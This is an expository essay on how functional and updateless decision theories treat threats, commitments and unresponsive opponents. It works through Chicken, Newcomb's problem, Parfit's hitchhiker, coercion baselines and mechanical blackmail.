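# How logical decision theories respond to threats from agents that cannot be reasoned with

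## Chicken, commitment and decision theories that choose policies

Logical decision theories are theories of rational choice for agents that other agents can predict. On most accounts of rational choice, an agent compares the acts currently available to it and takes the one with the best prospects. Under a logical decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in the predictions of people who worked out beforehand what it would do. In practice, this usually means choosing a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face. The two main logical decision theories are functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*,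 a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong.

Defenders of logical decision theories hold that an agent who follows one should not give in to threats. This claim is hardest to defend when the opponent cannot be reasoned with. Suppose a driver on a one-lane road sees something coming towards her, and nothing she does now will change its course. It might be a boulder, or it might be a car whose driver has thrown his steering wheel out of the window because he expected her to swerve once he had done so. Almost everyone would say she should swerve for the boulder. The car is a less clear case, because its driver acted on a guess about her, and he might have kept his steering wheel if he had known she would never swerve. When should an agent that follows a logical decision theory swerve for such an opponent, when should it refuse, and is the distinction between those cases defensible?

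### Chicken and the steering wheel

Game theorists call the drivers' game Chicken. Each driver chooses to go straight or swerve without seeing the other's choice. The best outcome for each is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is the crash. In the table, the first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
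| She swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| She goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each driver wants an outcome. If the two could agree to let a fair coin decide who swerves, each would get 5 half the time and −1 the other half, or 2 on average. No other arrangement that treats them equally gives them a higher average.

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the opponent. If he is certain to swerve, her best response is to go straight, which gives her 5 instead of 0. If he is certain to go straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −100. When she is unsure, let p be the probability that he goes straight. Going straight is then worth 5 − 105p to her and swerving is worth −p. Because the crash is so bad, she should swerve if p exceeds just 5/104, about 4.8 per cent.

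If neither driver randomises, the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which each driver's choice is a best response to the other's. Either she goes straight and he swerves, or the reverse. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise and go straight 4.8 per cent of the time, which pays each of them about −0.05 on average, slightly worse than if both simply swerved. The payoffs give no reason to expect one of the first two equilibria over the other, but a move before the game can settle which one occurs. In the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, one player rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the car as the two approach. With the payoffs above, the other driver must now choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for going straight. She swerves, and he gets 5 because he removed his own option to swerve.

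The economist Schelling (1956) gave the classic account of such moves in *An Essay on Bargaining*. In his road example, two dynamite trucks meet where there is room for only one, and one of them has to back up. He argued that the outcome often depends on a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In game theory, a commitment is a step that removes an agent's later ability to choose otherwise. Schelling illustrated this with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can announce that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and he can prove it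 by showing the seller the contract.

Schelling stressed that the other side must be able to see the commitment, since otherwise it only restricts the buyer. The commitment must also be hard to undo, because the seller could look for the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Both sides can also commit themselves. If buyer and seller bargain by post and each signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions. Later writers discuss this danger as commitment races.

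Two of his remarks apply directly to opponents that cannot be reasoned with. He says that a party who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. He also says that a threat of mutual destruction is useless against an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. A boulder in the road is the extreme case of both, and drivers always yield to it even though it has no skill at bargaining.

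Schelling assumed that the person facing a commitment treats it as a fact and plays her best response to it. Once one party has made a firm offer, he wrote, the other can take it or leave it, and chooses to take it. Whether a rational agent always reasons this way depends on which decision theory is right.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Nearly all decision theorists agree that a rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the act. They disagree about what "given the act" means. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box B alone or both box B and a transparent box A containing $1,000. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent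 would take only box B, and nothing if she predicted both.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates each act by what it would cause. She imagines changing the act and everything causally downstream of it, while holding the rest of the world fixed. The contents of box B were settled before she chose, so the probability that it is full is the same for both acts. Taking both boxes is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, and she takes both. A competent predictor can foresee this, so CDT agents nearly always find box B empty and get $1,000.

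Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats her own act as evidence and chooses the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she took only box B would make it 99 per cent likely that the box is full, for an expected $990,000, while learning that she took both gives an expected $11,000. So she takes one box and usually ends up rich. The same reasoning fails her in the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. There the EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although giving it up does not lower her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this example is confused when spelled out, and they keep it for its place in the history of the debate, but they think that EDT agents make the same mistake in cleaner cases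 by acting on correlations that their acts do nothing to sustain.

Both the CDT agent and the EDT agent swerve when they face the car without a steering wheel. The CDT agent swerves because the wheel is already gone and she cannot change that. The EDT agent swerves because she has seen that the wheel is missing, so going straight would only be evidence that she will crash. Neither gives any weight to why the wheel is missing.

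### Functional decision theory

FDT rests on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function, and they must agree unless one malfunctions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other shows it too. It makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer does not change. The calculators' colours are not linked in this way. Even if both are pink, one would still be pink had the owner of the other bought a green model.

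A good predictor is related to an agent as one calculator is to the other. The predictor has a model of how the agent decides, and if the model is accurate, it gives the same answer as the agent. Errors in the model weaken the dependence between prediction and decision but don't remove it. The purest case is a prisoner's dilemma between exact psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because doing so gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. An FDT agent reasons that her twin is thinking the same way and will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, so she cooperates. In Chicken against an exact twin, the same reasoning leaves her with 0 if she swerves or −100 if she doesn't, so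 she swerves.

The formal rule follows the one for CDT closely. An FDT agent takes the act a that maximises

E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

Here V is the utility of the outcome and E its expected value. P is the agent's probability distribution over states of the world, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph of how facts, both logical and physical, depend on one another. The variable FDT(P, G, x) in her model represents the output of her own decision procedure on those inputs. The operator do(…), which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets this variable to a chosen value, recomputes whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else unchanged.

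In Newcomb's problem, the graph has an arrow from the decision procedure to the predictor's forecast. Setting the output to "one box" makes box B 99 per cent likely to be full, so the FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT: $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The smoking lesion graph has no arrow from the decision procedure to the cancer, so the FDT agent smokes.

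This rule differs from CDT in two ways. First, a CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the procedure that produces the act. Second, a CDT agent uses what she sees to rule out the possibilities that conflict with it, while an FDT agent uses it to identify which of her outputs she is now choosing, such as the output for "box full" or "box empty". The FDT agent then asks what follows from that output everywhere, including in situations she can see she is not in. This second difference matters more when an opponent's course is already fixed.

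Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in FDT. Pearl gave an account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent has to ask what the world would be like if a mathematical function had a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical and point out that people manage this sort of reasoning well enough in practice. That may be true in Newcomb's problem, where the description of the case supplies the graph. In chicken, however, the agent's whole decision may depend on whether there is an arrow from her decision procedure to the missing steering wheel, and FDT gives her no method for finding out.

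### Updateless decision theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, and it calls S as a subroutine. The consequences of S returning Y on input X are determined by how the world program would run if S returned Y every time it received X. If the world program also contains a predictor running a copy of S, or something logically equivalent to S, the output changes there too.

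In this first version the algorithm looks for the best output for the input it has received. Dai revised it in February 2010 so that it looks for the best policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions out in full under Dai's names for them, UDT1 and UDT1.1. The revised algorithm gives every policy f a score:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible E

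The symbols have these meanings:

- f is a policy, a function that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive.
- E is one complete way things might go: an execution history for each of the world programs that the agent cares about.
- M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run in just that way if the agent's algorithm implemented f. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.
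- U(E) is the utility of that history.
- EU(f) is the expected utility of the policy.

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score, and when an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). The sum doesn't depend on the current input. The agent calculates it from its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything, and doesn't recalculate after later observations, which is why the approach is called "updateless". Observations still affect what the agent does, because a policy can prescribe different outputs for different inputs, but they don't change which policy is best.

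Chicken shows why choosing policies instead of outputs matters. Suppose two copies of one agent drive at each other, and each sees only whether its own car is the red one or the blue one, with equal chances of either. Always going straight yields −100, and always swerving yields 0. Going straight in the red car and swerving in the blue yields 5 in the red car and −1 in the blue, an average of 2. The reverse policy has the same average. An agent that compares whole policies finds these two, and if it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, both copies choose the same one. The colour of the car then coordinates them as a coin flip would. An agent that considers only what to do in the red car has to guess what its copy will do in the blue one, and it may guess wrong.

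Refusing to update has its most uncomfortable consequence in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, the policy of paying leaves the agent with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, and the policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing the coin land heads and knowing that it will get nothing back. CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although, as the forum encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before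 the toss.

FDT and UDT agree on most of the standard problems, and some of the difference between them is notation, since FDT uses a graph where UDT uses a mathematical intuition about programs. The rule in the 2017 paper selects acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives FDT in that form and calls it updateless for that reason. The theories still differ in that a UDT agent scores policies from a prior she never updates, whereas the P in FDT is the model the agent brings to the problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares allow to include what she has learned so far. If an opponent fixed his course long ago, it can matter a good deal whether the agent reasons from what she believed before or after she knew about him.

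FDT and UDT both count as logical decision theories because they follow the same principle, which Arbital states as choosing as if one controlled the logical output of one's decision algorithm. Under either theory, the agent compares her options by varying that output, and her physical movements are among its consequences. Arbital describes LDT as a family of theories in which none is yet clearly better than the others.

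### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent does better by following a policy than by choosing the act that looks best at the time. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. Nobody can enforce the promise, but the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

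Once the agent is safe in the city, paying the driver would only lose her $1,000. A CDT agent keeps the money because paying can no longer affect the rescue. An EDT agent also keeps it because she already knows she is in the city, so paying would be evidence only that she will have $1,000 less. But both agents could have predicted this while still in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay. The driver can tell, and in 99 cases out of 100 she drives on without the agent.

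If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about payers and non-payers alike, then before she decides, an agent whose policy is to pay has a 0.99 chance of getting the lift and losing $1,000, and a 0.01 chance of being left behind and losing $1,000,000. Its expected loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. An agent whose policy is to keep the money has a 0.99 chance of being left behind and a 0.01 chance of a free ride, so its expected loss is $990,000. The policy of paying is better by $979,010, even though the act of paying, once the agent is at the cash machine, leaves it $1,000 worse off.

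An FDT agent reaches this answer in the city by considering what her decision procedure outputs for the input "I have arrived". If it output "keep the money", the driver would very probably have read her differently and left her in the desert, so she pays. A UDT agent pays because her best policy maps that input to "pay", and arriving gives her no reason to choose a new one.

Not everyone accepts that paying is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the hitchhiker's choice has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million before choosing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes the orthodox position that the rational choice in that version is to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more. He considers it irrelevant that those who irrationally take one box tend to end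 up with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent with advance notice would gladly bind herself to take one box, and that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act predictably as though one had. A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, keeps the recommendations but gives up the claim that they come from decision theory, treating them instead as something like cooperating with one's past self.

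The hitchhiker resembles Schelling's house buyer, since both gain from being unable to do later what will then look best. The buyer needs a contract for this, while the logical decision theorist claims to need only a policy. But a policy can replace a contract only if the other party can tell what it is. The driver needs little accuracy, since with these stakes the policy of paying does better once she is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time. If she gives everyone a lift without looking at them, however, her choice doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Paying her then costs $1,000 and gains the agent nothing, so FDT and UDT agents keep the money, as CDT and EDT agents do.

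## Natural obstacles, fixed opponents and threats

A boulder rolling down a hill would have come whatever the agent planned to do about it, just as the driver who gives everyone a lift would have given her one whatever she planned to do. The man who threw away his steering wheel, however, may have done so because he predicted how she would respond.

People say that neither the boulder nor the man can be reasoned with, but the phrase covers three different properties. An opponent is deterministic if it follows a fixed rule without randomness. It is unresponsive if nothing the agent does now will change what it does. It is independent of her policy if she would have met it just as often, and it would have followed the same rule, whatever policy she had for such encounters. Only independence determines whether an agent that follows a logical decision theory (an LDT agent) has any reason to depart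 from her ordinary best response.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem could be a deterministic computer program, and what it put in box B would still depend on the agent's policy. A rockfall triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom is random, but no policy of the agent's changes the odds, so she just gets out of the way.

Unresponsiveness is no better as a guide. The same predictor is unresponsive by the time the agent chooses, but her policy still matters. A bear that chases people who run responds to what she does now. She should take that into account when deciding whether to run, but so should a CDT agent, because the bear's habits don't depend on a forecast of her policy.

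### Swerving for a natural boulder

A natural boulder is a fixed obstacle or opponent whose existence and behaviour do not depend on how anyone was expected to respond to it. Suppose one comes down the hill on a fraction q of the agent's trips, and let W be the value to her of a trip without a boulder. With the payoffs from Chicken, swerving costs her 1 and a crash costs her 100. A UDT agent scores the two policies like this:

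EU(swerve for boulders) = q × (−1) + (1 − q) × W

EU(go straight) = q × (−100) + (1 − q) × W

Swerving is better by 99q per trip. If boulders appear on one trip in 10,000, the difference is only 0.0099, but swerving is better for any q above zero. The same q appears in both lines because her policy changes the outcome of meeting a boulder, from −100 to −1, but not how often she meets one.

An FDT agent reaches the same answer from her graph. Arrows run from rain and loose soil to the boulder, and from her decision procedure to her steering, but none runs from her decision procedure to the boulder. Setting the procedure's output to "swerve" therefore changes her steering but not the boulder. If she has already updated on seeing the boulder, she compares −1 with −100. If she hasn't, she multiplies both numbers by q, which doesn't change their order. She therefore swerves whether or not she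 updates on what she sees, and CDT and EDT agents swerve too.

The comparison can change once q depends on the policy. For simplicity, let W be 0. If she meets boulders at rate s when her policy is to swerve and at rate r when it is to go straight, the two policies are worth −s and −100r. Going straight is then better only if r is less than a hundredth of s. This might be true of a strategic boulder, which is a fixed opponent that exists, or is fixed as it is, because someone or some process gains when others give way.

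### Who or what is behind the opponent

If someone levers the boulder loose to clear the road for himself, it rolls exactly as it would have after heavy rain. It is just as deterministic and unresponsive, but whether it falls may now depend on the policies of the people below.

An agent should get out of the way of a charging bull. The bull is hardly deterministic and may well turn when she turns, but it cannot work out what she would do, and her policy had no part in starting the charge. A dog that growls at the table because growling has got it food reasons no better than the bull, but the family's habit of giving in caused the growling and will cause more of it. This is ordinary cause and effect, so even a CDT agent who expects to go on living with the dog has a reason to stop giving it food when it growls.

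In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so the other driver has to yield once she realises this. She cannot tell from the car's motion whether it is a natural boulder, because its brakes failed, or a strategic one, because he was relying on her to swerve. The road, the speed and the payoffs are the same in both cases, but an LDT agent might swerve if the brakes failed and go straight if the driver was relying on her to swerve.

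Some opponents cannot change their position because they lack the authority. Schelling imagines a buyer's agent whose board has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months. Arguing with the agent is useless. The limit is a natural obstacle if $16,000 is all the money the board has. But if the board chose that limit because it expected the seller to accept it, the seller is in effect bargaining with the board. The same distinction applies to a company that staffs its complaints line with people who cannot grant refunds, and to the union leaders in another of Schelling's examples, who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not settle for less even if they wanted to.

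A fanatic may be willing to die rather than compromise. If he would attack whether or not anyone ever gave in to him, the agent should treat him as she treats the weather. But someone may have chosen him to carry out the threat, in which case she should consider whoever chose him. Schelling mentions giving sadists the authority to punish, and using thugs to collect extortion money, as ways to make a threat believable. A fanatic may also make demands only of people he expects to comply. Her policy then affects her chance of encountering him, even though his convictions may have nothing to do with her.

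### A stone marked "Threat"

In a 2024 forum post, Mikhail Samin proposed that LDT agents yield to threats with a carefully chosen probability. He applied this to a stone with "Threat" written on it, even if the stone's behaviour seems not to depend on the agent's response. He argued that people will throw fewer stones at an agent who considers only what her opponents do, not how they work inside.

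A commenter objected that this could not be right for an actual stone. Samin's method requires the agent to know the other player's payoffs, and he advised refusing when she knows nothing about them. Taken literally, that means a driver should keep going while a boulder rolls towards her. The commenter thought she would obviously swerve, both for the boulder and for an animal too stupid to model her thoughts. If so, opponents have an incentive to act like stones. The commenter also asked whether anyone could state a version of LDT that mathematically implies Samin's recommendations, and Samin did not supply one in his reply.

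Samin said that by "stone" he had meant a player with very deterministic behaviour in a game with known payoffs. He said that FDT and UDT agents swerve for boulders only to the extent that swerving doesn't lead to more boulders. He later added that LDT agents refuse to swerve for an opponent who turned himself into a boulder because he expected agents to swerve, whether or not the opponent had LDT agents in mind.

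Samin's first answer agrees with the calculation for natural boulders, but it gives up part of the original advice. An agent who swerves only for natural stones has to know or guess where a stone came from, so she cannot also ignore how stones work.

His later addition goes further than the calculation supports. Suppose a driver throws away his steering wheel after watching a thousand ordinary motorists, nearly all of whom swerved. He did it to profit from people who give way, so he is a strategic boulder, and Samin's rule tells the agent to refuse. But the driver based his forecast on those motorists. If the agent's decision procedure has little in common with theirs, her policy barely affects her chance of meeting him, and she does better to swerve. Samin could answer that agents like her are common enough to change what such drivers expect, or that news of her refusals will spread. Either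 might be true, but both are empirical claims that the driver's motive doesn't establish. FDT's lack of a general method for finding out which arrows belong in the graph is also a problem here.

The idea of treating natural and designed opponents differently predates this exchange. Arbital's discussion of the Ultimatum Game, which sets out a proposal by Yudkowsky, relies on it. In that game, one player proposes a split of $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. One of Arbital's examples is a robot programmed to reject every offer below $9. If agents always gave such robots what they demanded, a player who could rewrite himself would gain by becoming one. So an agent who believes that someone designed the robot should not reliably give in. This reasoning does not apply to natural features of the environment. In Arbital's example, a farmer should not turn down the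 grain a field yields because the amount is "unfair".

A poor field may yield a farmer only a tenth of the grain she thinks her work deserves. Nobody set the yield low to find out how little she would accept, and no policy about which harvests to accept will raise it. If the field instead yields the full amount and a local strongman takes nine-tenths, she ends up with the same amount of grain, but he may well have chosen his share based on what she would put up with.

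### Threats and warnings

A threat is a conditional plan to harm the target at a cost to the threatener, adopted to change what the target does. In Schelling's similar account, someone who makes a threat asserts that he will do something he would clearly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police if he stays is different, because you would want to call them anyway. Schelling suggests calling this a "warning". A warning gives the other person true information about what will happen, and it can leave both sides better off.

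Schelling would call throwing away the steering wheel a commitment rather than a threat, because the driver will go straight whatever the other player does, whereas carrying out a threat depends on what she does. The distinction makes little practical difference in Chicken. Throwing away the wheel still meets the definition of a threat used here, because the crash happens only if she refuses to swerve, he also loses 100 if it happens, and he arranged things this way to make her swerve.

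Schelling finds a particularly clear threat in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner whom he means to execute and has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo wants her and threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Torture is now useful to Angelo, but only as a threat. The sister would have done better not to let him know who she was.

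As a rough test, the target of a threat would have been better off if the threatener had known beforehand that his threat couldn't reach her, whereas people are generally glad to be able to receive a warning. A driver is glad to see a boulder coming. If another driver has thrown away his steering wheel, she would rather see that too, but she would have been safer if he had believed she was blind, because then he would have gained nothing by throwing it away. *Factors of extortion scenarios* draws a related contrast, that giving in to extortion encourages other people to extort the target too, while a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to harm her.

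The distinction matters in ordinary life, for example when paying rent. A landlord who tells his tenant to pay $1,000 a month or leave isn't making a threat in this sense if someone else would pay $1,000 for the flat. He gains by evicting a tenant who doesn't pay, and he would do so even if evictions never persuaded anybody to pay. A policy of refusing would therefore get her evicted. Samin says that LDT agents pay their rent for this reason, as long as they are sure that nobody has modified himself to make the situation look this way.

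The case gets harder if nobody else wants the flat and an eviction would cost the landlord $3,000 in legal fees. He would then lose money by evicting her, and he mentions eviction only to make her pay, so it fits the definition of a threat. She should still pay. If the landlord could have foreseen that she would never pay, he would not have given her the keys, so she is in the same position as the hitchhiker who has reached the city. Now suppose that halfway through the lease he demands an extra $500 a month and threatens the same eviction if she refuses. He would have let the flat to her without the extra money. If he had expected her to refuse, he probably would not have asked, so an LDT agent has a reason to refuse.

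Some violent demands are also closer to warnings than to threats. Bandits might be able to kill a village's farmers at little risk and take all their wheat, but offer to leave in return for half of it. They would gain from attacking even if fear of an attack never made anyone hand over wheat, so an LDT farmer gives them the half. A policy of never giving in to threats therefore still allows farmers to give in to many demands, but they must judge whether the bandits really would attack.

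### Choosing a baseline

The landlord's two demands differ in what would have happened if he had expected the tenant to refuse. Philosophers who write about coercion also define threats by comparison with an alternative course of events, which they call the baseline. Most of them start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, writers in this tradition call a proposal a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

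Whether a proposal counts as a threat can depend on whether it is compared with what usually happens or with what ought to happen. Nozick gave the example of a slave owner who regularly beats his slave, and one day says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses is no worse off than on any other day. But it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because he should not be beaten at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

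That may be the right verdict on whether the owner coerced the slave, but it doesn't settle what an LDT agent in the slave's position should do. If the owner beats people out of cruelty and would continue whatever the slave's policy was, refusing gains the slave nothing, and he should do the task if it is less bad than the beating. If the owner instead keeps up the beatings so that he always has something to trade, a policy of refusing might remove his reason for them. The owner has no moral excuse in either case, but the slave needs to predict what the owner would do if he expected refusal, and the slave can't infer that from the moral baseline or the record of past beatings.

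Other baselines come closer for some purposes. The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, which concerns a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they would normally be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly what remains when the proposer's own contribution is taken away. Without the merchant the customers would have no goods at all, so his higher price is still an offer. This baseline works well for the steering wheel case, since the road would be clear without the other driver, but less well for the tenant. If taking away the landlord also takes away the flat, his demand for an extra $500 counts as an offer, even though he would have dropped it if he had expected her to refuse.

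The encyclopedia entry also describes the view of David Zimmerman, who considered an employer who offers starvation wages to someone destitute on an island. If the employer is preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the offer with how the worker would fare without that interference. That comparison is close to what an LDT agent needs, because the employer may be blocking the boats because he expects stranded people to accept his wages. But the agent would also want to know whether he would stop blocking them if nobody accepted. If he has another reason for keeping people on the island, a policy of refusing leaves the worker destitute.

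The paper *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls an account "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by how the target's situation changes. Accounts that focus on the person making the demand are more useful for LDT. Grant Lamond, for example, holds that a coercive threat is distinctive in that someone proposes to do something because it is unwelcome to the recipient. A landlord with another tenant waiting gains just as much from an eviction if the old tenant is glad to go, but Angelo would gain nothing by threatening a woman's brother if she didn't care what happened to him.

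Even so, a definition based on what the threatener gives up and aims for also covers behavior that defenders of LDT want from their agents. A player in the Ultimatum Game who says she will reject anything under $5 plans to harm the proposer, at a cost to herself, to change his offer. An agent who announces that she will ignore all threats does something similar, since both sides suffer if someone threatens her anyway and carries it out. One reply is that her policy still leaves the other player a fair share, whereas a threatener tries to get more than his own fair share. This reply relies on a "fair point", the division a player considers proper without threats, and so brings back a baseline that looks a lot like a moral one. Two players who disagree about what is fair can each regard the other as the one making threats.

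### Opponents who change what they want

If a statement counts as a threat only when carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, he can try to avoid making a threat by changing his own preferences. Suppose Angelo took a drug that made him enjoy torture for its own sake, so that the sister would believe him. Carrying out the threat would no longer leave him worse off. When he told her what he was going to do, he would be telling her accurately about his own incentives, which is how Schelling describes a warning.

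Schelling noticed the problem in a footnote, where he wrote that when someone commits himself first and announces it afterwards, the first step changes his real incentives and the second is, in effect, a warning. This is true of Schelling's house buyer once he has made his bet, and of a driver in another footnote who wins the right of way by being the first to insure himself fully and visibly against every contingency. The driver no longer has any incentive to avoid a collision, so everyone else has to yield.

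Samin's answer is to consider how the opponent came to want the harm. An opponent who harms the agent because he wants to is not carrying out a threat, unless somebody made him want to in order to influence her and would not otherwise have wanted the harm. Angelo had no wish to torture anyone before he took the drug, so wanting to do it now doesn't turn his threat into a warning. The insured driver's case is a matter of degree, since he may have bought his policy mainly for the usual reasons and partly so that other drivers would make way for him. An LDT agent considers how much less likely he would have been to buy it if he had expected them not to make way.

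This works when some earlier person made a choice with people like the agent in mind. It is less clear what to do when nobody chose. People who fly into a rage when someone crosses them often get their way, and natural selection may have favoured rage partly for that reason. On the definition used here, an enraged stranger would then be a strategic boulder, because the process that made him what he is did so because others gave way. But refusing him now will not make people like him rarer, because that selection took place long ago and depended on the responses of people whose decisions may have had little to do with the agent's.

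The stranger's origins suggest that an LDT agent should refuse, but the calculation favors yielding if a fight would be bad enough. She has to go by the calculation because her theory requires choosing the policy with the best results. An opponent's history matters to her only as evidence about whether her policy makes a difference. The stranger may also be learning from how people treat him today, which would give her a reason to stand firm that doesn't depend on his ancestors.

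## The argument for refusing threats

An LDT agent has a reason to refuse an opponent only if her policy affects how often she meets opponents like him. Defenders of these theories think that with threats it usually does. Threats are risky to make, so people who make them choose their targets, and they do best to leave alone anyone who would refuse. The argument has four premises:

1. The threatener decides whether to make the threat by predicting how the target will respond.
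2. Carrying out the threat would cost him something, so he makes it only if he expects her to yield.
3. His prediction tracks her policy, so he is much more likely to threaten her if she would yield than if she would refuse.
4. The threats she avoids by refusing would have cost her more in total than the threats that people carry out against her because she refuses.

If all four are true, refusing is the better policy. An LDT agent picks the better policy and keeps to it, so she refuses even after receiving a threat she knows is real.

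The fourth premise is a claim about quantities. Let t be the number of threats she can expect if her policy is to yield, and f the number if her policy is to refuse. Yielding to a threat costs her c, and having it carried out costs her D. The policy of yielding then costs t × c and the policy of refusing costs f × D, so refusing is better when

f / t < c / D

If the boulder is natural, f and t are equal, and she swerves because a crash is worse than swerving. The premises about the threatener give reason to think that f is smaller than t, but they don't show that it is small enough for refusing to be better. When the threatened harm is a thousand times worse than the demand, f has to be less than a thousandth of t.

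### Mechanical Blackmail

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein described a case in which a blackmailer cannot withdraw his threat once he has made it. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as the last of their test cases for FDT. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and he has written a program that will publish it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it, and it will publish the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. He would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay when she gets the letter announcing it. He predicts her perfectly. The agent has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

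The program is a strategic boulder because he would not have started it if he had expected her to refuse. If a faulty software update had started the same program on computers at random, it would be a natural boulder, and an FDT agent would pay as readily as a CDT agent.

A CDT agent treats the program as already running, compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An EDT agent also pays, because once she has seen the letter, refusing would be evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict that both will pay, which is why he sends them the letter. Either agent would have paid up to $1,000 for a chance to bind herself to refuse before he made his prediction.

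However, a CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would not turn herself into an FDT agent. In Arbital's example, she gains this ability at 7 a.m. She would make herself take one box from any predictor who learned about her after 7, because her rewriting can influence what that predictor sees. She would still take both boxes from a predictor who examined her at 6, even if it had foreseen the rewriting. By the same reasoning, she would make herself refuse blackmailers who study her after 7 but keep paying those who rely on earlier information.

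An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from her decision procedure's output on receiving the letter to the blackmailer's prediction, and another from his prediction to whether the letter arrives. If she sets the output to "pay", he starts the program and she loses $1,000, but if she sets it to "refuse", he never starts the program and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, as does a UDT agent. Neither agent ever receives the letter if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is fallible, one of them occasionally will, and critics such as Schwarz think it is irrational to refuse at that point.

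*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a second letter, also devised by Soares and Fallenstein, which contains no threat. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay, but an EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house has no termites.

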